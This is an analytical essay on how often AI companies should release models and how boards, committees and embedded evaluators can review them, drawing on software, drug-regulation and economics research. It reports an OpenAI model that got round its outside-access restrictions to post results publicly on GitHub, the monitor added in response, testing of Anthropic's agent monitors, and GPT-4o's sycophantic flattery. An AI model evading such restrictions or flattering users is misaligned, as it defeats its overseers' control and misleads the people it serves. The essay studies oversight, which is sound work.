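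Steady gains in capability can also make models suddenly more dangerous. A model that is only slightly better than the last at finding software weaknesses may be the first that can break into a well-protected system. A release that crosses such a threshold, as GPT-6 Astra did for OpenAI, needs more caution than a small improvement usually would. OpenAI partly accepts this. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

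OpenAI's 2023 plan left open who would decide when the stakes were no longer low. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the plan to an imagined ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

### Time to learn between steps

A lesson from one release can improve the next only if

time to notice a fault + time to fix it ≤ time until the next release.

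Anthropic's twelve launches came 30 days apart on average, and about two weeks apart in the autumn. Some faults take much longer than that to become known. OpenAI acknowledged 15 months after launching GPT-4o that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A company releasing a model every month would have launched about 15 more by then. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks 25 days after launch. On a monthly schedule, that would leave five days for repairs before the next release.

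More time between releases helps only if someone is free to use it. If the people who study the last model's failures are also preparing the next launch, they may have no chance to act on what they learn.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company did act. Employees had limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. In one instance, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

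OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published the account on 20 July.

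This is OpenAI's own account, and the replays could not reproduce every incident exactly, but it is good evidence that real use reveals things that tests miss. It also weakens the argument for frequent public releases, because OpenAI learned all this by monitoring a small group of employees, while it still had the power to stop. But employees do not represent all users, and monitoring them would probably not have revealed how months of intimate conversation affect a vulnerable teenager.

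### Twelve changes, shipped monthly or quarterly

Suppose that a company finishes one change a month, and that each change has an independent 5% chance of containing a serious fault. If it ships every change as soon as it is ready, the chance of at least one fault during the year is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

If it ships four batches of three, each batch has a 1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14% chance of containing a fault. The chance for the year is

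1 − (0.95^3)^4 = 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

Grouping the changes doesn't change this total, because the public gets the same twelve changes either way. There are fewer releases, but each is almost three times as likely to be faulty.

Batching delays exposure by an average of one month, because the three changes in a batch wait two months, one month and no time at all. But if users need eight weeks to notice a fault, they live with it for eight weeks on either schedule. The delay prevents harm only if staff use it to look for faults. Eight of the twelve changes wait at least a month, while the other four are finished just before a release and get no extra testing. If staff find and fix a third of the faults in the eight that wait, the chance of a fault reaching the public falls from 46% to 38%.

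Some faults come from two changes interacting. Twelve changes form 66 pairs however the company groups them, but the last quarterly batch adds 30 new pairs, while the last three monthly releases add 9, 10 and 11. Testers on the monthly schedule have less to check each time, but they must test twelve versions instead of four.

A fault is also harder to trace when several changes are released together. Engineers know where to start after a single change, but with three, the cause could be any one of them, any pair or all three together, which makes seven possibilities. The company also has more reason to hesitate before withdrawing a faulty batch, because it would lose two changes that may have been fine.

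Larger batches give reviewers more hours per release, but not necessarily more per change. Suppose a safety committee has 48 hours a year for reviews, and every release begins with a two-hour briefing. On the monthly schedule, it has four hours per release, which leaves two to examine the change. On the quarterly schedule, it has 12 hours per release, which leaves ten for three changes, or three hours and 20 minutes each. The committee could get much of this gain by shortening the briefings.

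So far the example treats changes as things that pile up, whereas a new model often replaces the last one. A company that trains a model every month but releases only every third one never exposes the public to faults that it fixed in between. If each of its four releases still had a 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance for the year would fall to

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%.

A larger release may well be riskier than a small one. The two schedules are equally risky if each quarterly release has about a 14% chance of a fault. Fewer, larger releases are safer if a release three times the size carries less than about three times the risk. There is too little public evidence on frontier models to tell whether this is true, but researchers have studied a similar question in ordinary software for years.

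### What software teams have found

Most of this research comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme on software delivery that Google later bought. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations between 2014 and 2017. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to invite colleagues (snowball sampling). Respondents said how often their organisation deployed code, how long finished code took to reach users, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. Batch size was hard to measure, so the researchers used deployment frequency as a stand-in.

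They then used a statistical procedure to sort the answers into groups. In 2017, teams in the best group deployed code 46 times as often as those in the worst and recovered from failures 170 times faster, and their changes were a fifth as likely to fail. The researchers concluded that teams do not have to trade speed for stability.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), based on almost 1,000 respondents, found four groups. The table gives the typical (median) answers.

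| Group | Deployment frequency | Changes that failed | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | several times a day | 0–15% | less than an hour |
| High | daily to weekly | 0–15% | less than a day |
| Medium | weekly to monthly | 0–15% | less than a day |
| Low | monthly to six-monthly | 46–60% | a week to a month |

The slowest group had a much higher failure rate than everyone else. Teams that deployed every week or two typically fell in the same failure band as teams that deployed several times a day. If the pattern held for AI models, it would be a reason to avoid quarterly releases, but only a weak reason to release more often than monthly.

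*Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, found that approval by an outside body was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. In 2019, DORA found that organisations were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. It found no evidence that formal approval reduced failures. DORA also suspected that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often, and its data supported this.

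These findings are serious, but they are weaker than they look. The surveys group organisations partly by speed, so a step that takes time pushes an organisation towards the low group even if it doesn't harm quality. Organisations may also add approvals because their systems are fragile or have failed before. Approvals could then be preventing some failures even if these organisations still fail at least as often as others. Each survey compares organisations at one moment, and some may be both fast and stable because they have good engineers. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, recommended the book but noted that surveys capture subjective perceptions, and he wanted other teams to confirm the results by other methods.

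Releasing more often does not bring stability by itself, either. Between 2016 and 2017, the low performers in *Accelerate* began to deploy more often, and their typical failure rate rose from 16–30% to 31–45%. Forsgren and colleagues suspected that these teams were working harder without investing enough in quality. An AI company that shortened its testing to release more often could see its failure rate rise too.

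### How far does this apply to AI models?

DORA counts a change as a failure if it degrades the service and someone has to fix it. An outage fits that definition well, since customers complain within minutes. But a model that misleads its users or explains how to make a weapon may run perfectly, so nobody would record a failure. Rapid releases could make such faults harder to count, because the company might replace the model before anyone noticed them.

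Fast recovery is also less useful for an AI model than for ordinary software. A software team can undo a bad update within the hour, and the service is as good as before. An AI company can restore its previous model just as quickly, but it can't take back dangerous instructions that someone has already copied.

DORA's *Working in small batches* recommends pieces of work that take hours or a few days, partly because a small change is easier to review and repair. Even a minor model update is not a small batch in this sense. Further training can alter numbers throughout the model, and no reviewer can read those numbers to see how its behaviour will change, as they might with twenty changed lines of code.

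Some of DORA's advice still applies. DORA warns against working in small batches and then regrouping them for release, because this delays feedback. Quarterly sign-off would regroup routine updates in this way. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also warns against putting every change through the same process. It recommends review by colleagues and automated tests for most changes, with extra scrutiny for the risky ones. It leaves decisions that trade time to market against business risk to senior boards. Launching a frontier model is surely such a decision, so the research is a better argument against sending every update to the directors than against sending them the most dangerous models.

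### Gradual adoption as a way to learn

Economists have asked how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

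Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the current belief that it is, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls:

μ(t) = μ₀ × e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀ × e^(−λt)).

If the new technology suits every sector as well as the old one, with quality N against O for the old, a sector should switch when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N)].

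The left side is the gain from switching today. On the right, μ × λ is the current yearly chance of a disaster, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracketed term is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the damage beyond the new technology's output. δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The safest sectors should therefore switch first and the others later, as fear of a disaster fades.

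In the paper's numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched would be stuck with the new technology, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly here because the damage grows with its capability, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with its distant benefits. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

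These numbers are not a forecast for AI. The example starts with both technologies equally good, so at first nobody gains by switching. Under the condition above, even the safest sectors would wait about 18 years in the first case and 9 in the second. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting the results and acknowledge great uncertainty about the true values.

The model also gives little support to short delays. With the same numbers, waiting 45 days lowers the estimated probability of a disaster from 20% to 19.9%. A company that delays a release by six weeks therefore learns almost nothing about the risk unless it spends that time testing the AI system.

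The economic model also concerns how widely people use a technology, not how often a company updates it. When a company gives all its customers a slightly better AI system overnight, capability increases only a little, but adoption of the new system increases greatly. Staged release is closer to what the economists had in mind.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how few sectors have switched. OpenAI's argument assumes instead that people learn through use. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) worked out what follows if OpenAI is right about that. His model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes any harm more likely to appear before the second.

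Take an AI system that brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 3 if it is harmful. Suppose that there is a 45% chance that it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Using the system everywhere in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35, which looks like a bad idea. But full use reveals for certain whether the system is harmful. If people can stop using it, they continue only in the 55% of cases where it is safe, and the total becomes

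−0.35 + 0.9 × 0.55 × 1 ≈ 0.15.

It is therefore worth accepting an expected loss at first to learn. If people cannot stop, they expect the same loss in the second period too, for a total of −0.35 × 1.9 ≈ −0.67. With these numbers, the best choice is not to start. When the danger is somewhat less likely, Gans finds that a limited first step can still be worthwhile even if nobody can reverse it.

The disagreement is largely about which harms a company can reverse. A company can correct a model that flatters its users or gives poor medical advice, sometimes only after someone is hurt, but it cannot recover a stolen model. OpenAI could not fully undo the GitHub incident either. It quickly closed the public post, which described a faster way to train a small language model, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. Nobody was harmed,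 but a dangerous discovery would have been just as hard to take back.

### What if capability keeps growing inside the company?

Slower releases leave a company's employees with models that the public does not have. Only scattered examples show how large this gap is, and OpenAI's long-running model is one of the clearest. When OpenAI described the model's misbehaviour in July 2026, the model was still in limited internal use, about two months after the company announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

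If two months is typical and capability doubles every four, employees are using models that can complete tasks about 41% longer than those available to customers. Adding the average wait of 45 days for a quarterly board meeting would bring the gap to 106 days and the difference to

2^(106/122) ≈ 1.83,

or 83%. This is only a rough illustration, since models do not improve smoothly and one model says little about the rest. But it shows that a fairly short wait for sign-off could double the difference between what a company has and what everyone else can examine.

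The gap matters more if the unreleased models help to build their successors. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with technical problems because AI agents now did much of that work. But more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, and people still decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" a system. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* estimates that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

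Delaying a release does not slow this work. Outside researchers and lawmakers would judge AI by models that are further behind the best ones, and OpenAI's hope that society will adapt step by step would be harder to fulfil. To give safety time to keep pace, OpenAI has written in support of being able to slow frontier development, which goes well beyond changing release dates.

Directors would have the same problem as outsiders if they saw each model only when managers wanted to launch it. By then, staff might have been using it for months. A safety committee could instead start its review when internal deployment begins and set conditions for wider use by staff, much as Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model in 2026. The committee could then learn about the model while testers were still working on it, and finish much of its review before the model was ready for customers.

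## Can boards and committees review faster without reviewing less?

The delay between a finished model and a decision consists of days spent waiting for a meeting and hours spent examining evidence. A company can cut the waiting to almost nothing without weakening the review. The examination is harder to shorten. A committee that starts its review during internal deployment needs fewer days at the end, but it still has to do the same reading, and some reforms that speed up decisions leave directors with less time for each model.

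### Removing the wait

The simplest reform is to let the committee meet on demand. Four people can hold a video call within a day or two of receiving a report if they have agreed to be available.

The committee can also delegate authority to one or two members. This is safer for stopping a launch than for allowing one, because managers will soon learn who is easiest to persuade if any member can approve a release alone. If any member can hold a release for a week, a worried director doesn't have to find a majority over a weekend, and a mistaken hold only delays the release by seven days.

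In a tiered system, the board or a committee signs off only on major releases, while managers approve the rest and report them afterwards. Someone has to decide which releases are major, and managers in a hurry have a reason to pick the lower tier. A written rule would limit this. For example, a release could count as major if the model reaches a new danger level, gains a new way of acting on other systems, or scores worse than its predecessor on a safety test by more than a stated amount.

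Directors can also read the evidence as it arrives, during training and internal use, instead of all at once. The European Medicines Agency did this with BioNTech and Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. It began reviewing data on 6 October, while the main trial was still running, received the formal application on 1 December and recommended approval on 21 December. The whole review took 76 days, only 20 of them after the formal application.

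The same approach would have helped with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's final report arrived only four days before the launch, but directors who had read the preliminary findings could have concentrated on what had changed. They would have needed a reliable list of changes, because OpenAI supplied new versions of the model in between.

Early evidence can also reveal dangers that a final test would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

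### Forty hours a quarter

Suppose that a safety committee can spend 40 hours a quarter examining models. That is about three hours a week for each member, which is a lot for people who may sit on other boards. With two releases in the quarter, the committee can give each one 20 hours. With ten, it can give each one four:

hours per release = 40 / number of releases.

At Anthropic's average of three launches a quarter, each one would get 13 hours and 20 minutes. The five launches of autumn 2026 would have had eight hours each.

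Now suppose that a proper examination takes ten hours. Ten releases need 100 hours, so the committee can finish four and leave six waiting. After a year at this rate, 24 releases would be waiting, however often the committee met. Meeting on demand helps a committee that has enough hours but too few meetings, but it can't clear a backlog caused by too few hours.

The table shows how several reforms would affect the ten releases. The numbers are invented.

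| Reform | Hours available | Hours needed | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet on demand | 40 | 100 | No wait for a meeting, but the same backlog |
| Split into two pairs | 80 | 100 | More models reviewed, with fewer directors on each |
| Read evidence during training | 40 | 120 | Less reading at the end, but more in total |
| Fully examine three major releases, and spend an hour on each of the others | 40 | 37 | No backlog, if the sorting is right |
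| Hire staff who halve the directors' reading | 40 | 50 | A small backlog, and some reliance on the staff |
| Pay directors for more time | 100 | 100 | No backlog, at a higher cost |

Splitting a committee of four into pairs lets it review more releases, but each review is more likely to miss a flaw. If each director has an even chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others, all four will miss it about 6% of the time, and a pair will miss it 25% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because directors who read the same summary tend to miss the same things.

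Reading results during training takes more time in total because some will be out of date by launch and directors will have to read the new ones. I've assumed twelve hours per model instead of ten. This is still worthwhile if the committee has time to spare mid-quarter, but an already overloaded committee would fall further behind.

Tiered review saves the most time in this example, leaving the committee three spare hours a quarter. A full review of a minor release takes nine hours more than the usual review, so the committee could do one every third quarter. If it picked the release at random, managers would have some reason not to disguise a major release as a minor one.

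The most direct solution is to pay directors to work more hours. Ten full reviews a quarter would take each director a hundred hours, or about one working day a week. A leading AI company can afford that. A director who earns much of their income from the company may find it harder to oppose its managers, but so may a director who has only four hours to understand a model.

### Changes approved in advance

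A committee can also approve some changes before anyone makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward if it wants to retrain the software regularly. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

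The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks manufacturers for

- a description of each planned modification, specific enough to test,
- a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the results a new version must achieve and the way it will reach users, and
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

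The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on the idea gives an example of what a plan does and doesn't cover. Software monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Under a plan to reduce false alarms, the manufacturer can retrain the software and release the new version if it gives fewer false alarms and still catches as many emergencies. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance, the manufacturer needs a new review before offering that feature, because the plan covered only detection.

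A version that fails one of the tests in the protocol also falls outside the plan. A change to the device's intended use or a significant change to the plan itself generally does too.

A safety committee could approve a similar plan for a chatbot. The plan might let managers change the model's tone, improve its coding or reduce needless refusals, as long as every new version passed a fixed set of safety tests, including tests of long conversations. The committee would still review any release that reached a new danger level, gave the model access to a new kind of tool or was aimed at children. The plan should also expire, perhaps after six months, because tests become less useful as models change.

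In the 40-hour example, suppose such a plan takes 15 hours to approve and cuts the time for each of the seven minor releases from an hour to 15 minutes. It would save a modest 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 hours a quarter and take almost nine months to make up for the approval time. The bigger advantage over ordinary tiers is that the directors would decide what counts as a minor change, and do so when no launch was waiting.

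Medical devices are an easier case than chatbots. The monitor in the FDA's example does one job, so its maker can measure most of what matters. People use chatbots for almost everything, so an update can pass every planned test and still make the model worse in a way the tests don't cover. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in the company's standard evaluations and user trials, but OpenAI had no specific test for the excessive flattery that led it to withdraw the update. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. A plan for chatbots would therefore need to exclude any update that a tester is concerned about, even if the tester can't explain why and all the scores are good.

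### What happens when reviewers race a deadline?

The best evidence on hasty approval comes from drug regulation. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline for standard applications was originally 12 months and later ten, while for priority applications it was six. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the effects of these deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008).

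They found that approvals had come to cluster in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, looking for safety problems that emerged once patients were using them.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
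| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. Suppose 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, which is odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying those odds by 5.5 gives a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before a deadline. The confidence interval is wide because withdrawals are rare, and its ends give withdrawal rates of under 3% and 36%.

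FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the finding. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. But difficult applications may take longer, and so reach the deadline more often, and the drugs in them may be riskier no matter when the agency approves them. The study could not rule out this explanation.

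Later work mostly supports a link between approval deadlines and safety problems. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues analyzed more data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might have cut short the final deliberations. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) studied 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Yet those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

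That last result is the most useful for AI companies. A short review can be good enough, since an easy case may need little time. Problems seem more likely when reviewers reach a fixed deadline before they have finished. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found a similar pattern with informal deadlines. Drug approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and the drugs approved in those surges were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths.

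None of these studies randomly assigned deadlines, and drug regulators spend months on data that part-time directors would see for a few hours. But a committee meeting two days before an announced launch is in much the same position as an FDA reviewer in the last week. The FDA could meet its deadlines by refusing an application or asking for more work, and approvals still bunched up. A committee that sets itself a time limit should therefore treat "not yet" as an ordinary answer, and the company should avoid announcing a launch date until it has the committee's decision. (Some tests also need a certain number of days, and no change to the committee's procedures will shorten those.)

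### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators could give directors better evidence sooner because they don't have to wait for a finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to employees.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier AI company in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They got less access there. They could not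 query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on 18 September. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team had six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

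The comparison with banks is only partly right. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, includes an interview with Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school. Hill explained that government examiners inside a large bank can order it to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in management or, in extreme cases, close it. Embedded evaluators can investigate and report, but they have no legal power to prevent the training or release of a model. Hill thought they look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

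She also acknowledged that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and critics have often accused them of being too close to the banks. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told the same reporters that evaluators without a veto can still force a company to make an informed decision. This role is limited, but it is what a safety committee most needs from evaluators, because the committee can delay a release but lacks the information.

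METR's work at Anthropic is mainly for the public. METR publishes its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them, though EconoTimes reports that the company can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them. These terms are better than earlier ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions to that review.

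Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious or unresolved concerns also go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would fill an important gap. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, but Anthropic makes about three launches a quarter, so directors who rely on these reports would often read about a model after its release.

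METR's first large assessment shows both the value of access and the delay involved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR published the assessment on 5 November, four days before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2.

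In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions. Anthropic's directors already owe the company confidentiality, so the reason doesn't apply to them, and they could ask for the full version.

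In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then the evidence was 113 days old. Directors would want to hear such a conclusion from someone other than management. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report itself but had not, and advised it to do so next time.

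Independence depends partly on money. METR relies on donations and says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to upset its client.

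The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even METR is not one, because it has too few staff, its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR has disclosed these ties. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to keep its findings from a board, which otherwise hears mostly from people with a much closer tie to the company.

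### Who tells the directors?

Directors learn about a model mostly from the managers who want to launch it. Those managers choose the tests, write the summaries and set the briefing date. They can influence the board's decision without lying, because a busy director may never ask about a test that isn't in the summary.

OpenAI's earlier board had an extreme version of this problem. Helen Toner, a former director, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. Taylor, the chair of the new board, replied that a review by an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the earlier board to remove Altman in 2023. His reply did not contradict her account of how the directors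 learned about ChatGPT.

Making a board stricter may not solve this. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled a chief executive who gets both better advice and closer supervision by telling the board more. If the board is too tough, the chief executive may tell it less. A safety committee with a strong power to delay releases therefore needs sources of information that managers do not control, such as its own analyst, direct access to evaluators and private conversations with safety staff.

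A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult the last of these can be. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was.

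ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter in which the researchers gave their side to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

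OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets even when the person meant to improve safety, and it may also enforce its rules more strictly against people who cause trouble. The public evidence is not enough to tell which happened here. OpenAI's safety committee could learn more by requesting the investigation file and interviewing the three researchers and METR without managers present.

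The dismissals may affect what directors hear even if OpenAI was right. The researchers feared that the company's communications about their case had discouraged open disagreement. An employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one apparently over contact with an approved evaluator, may decide to say only what a manager has cleared. OpenAI could limit the damage by stating exactly what staff may tell evaluators and directors and protecting anyone who follows those rules.

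### Real review or formality?

The easiest test is whether the committee ever changes anything, but a record of approvals means little at first. Suppose that a serious committee would send back one release in ten. The chance that it would approve twelve in a row is

0.9^12 ≈ 28%,

so a year without objections at Anthropic's pace would prove almost nothing. Three such years, or 36 approvals, would have a chance of about 2%. Even then, managers might have fixed the problems that they expected the committee to raise. Requests for another test, a smaller first group of users or a stronger safeguard are therefore better evidence than outright refusals, because a working committee should make them fairly often.

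If the company has already announced the release date and promised the model to large customers, directors can't object without causing public embarrassment, and few will do that over a doubtful test result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that outside assessors' work may "not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

An embedded evaluator could also test the committee directly by removing one serious finding from the briefing for an old release and giving the edited briefing to directors who had not seen the original. If nobody asked about the missing result, the committee would know it needed more time, better staff or different members.

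## When is review after deployment enough?

Even a fast committee can't read everything about every update before customers get it, so some review has to come later. For many updates that is enough, provided the company can notice a fault within days and undo it before it does much lasting harm. Faults that users can see for themselves often meet these conditions. Cases in 2026 where agents acted on other people's systems often did not, because weeks or months passed before anyone noticed.

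### What real use can reveal

Testers look for the problems they can imagine, and they have limited time. If 100 testers each hold 100 conversations a day with a model, they hold 300,000 in a month. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, users would pass the testers' total in about six minutes. A fault that appears once in a million conversations would have about a three in four chance of escaping the testers, but users would encounter it about 500 times a week.

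Companies run most commercial models on their own computers and give customers access over the internet. They can therefore replace a faulty model for everyone at once or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch.

Reviewing models after deployment also avoids delaying sound ones. If one release in twenty has a serious fault, a company that holds every release for review delays 19 sound models for each faulty one.

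### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known withdrawal was of an update to GPT-4o, almost a year after the model's hurried original testing. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

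| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began rolling out the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed account |

The fault came from the way OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's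 early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process did not yet include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had only the vague unease of some expert testers to weigh against the good results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

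OpenAI should have given the doubts more weight because of its own published rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test of whether the model followed that section.

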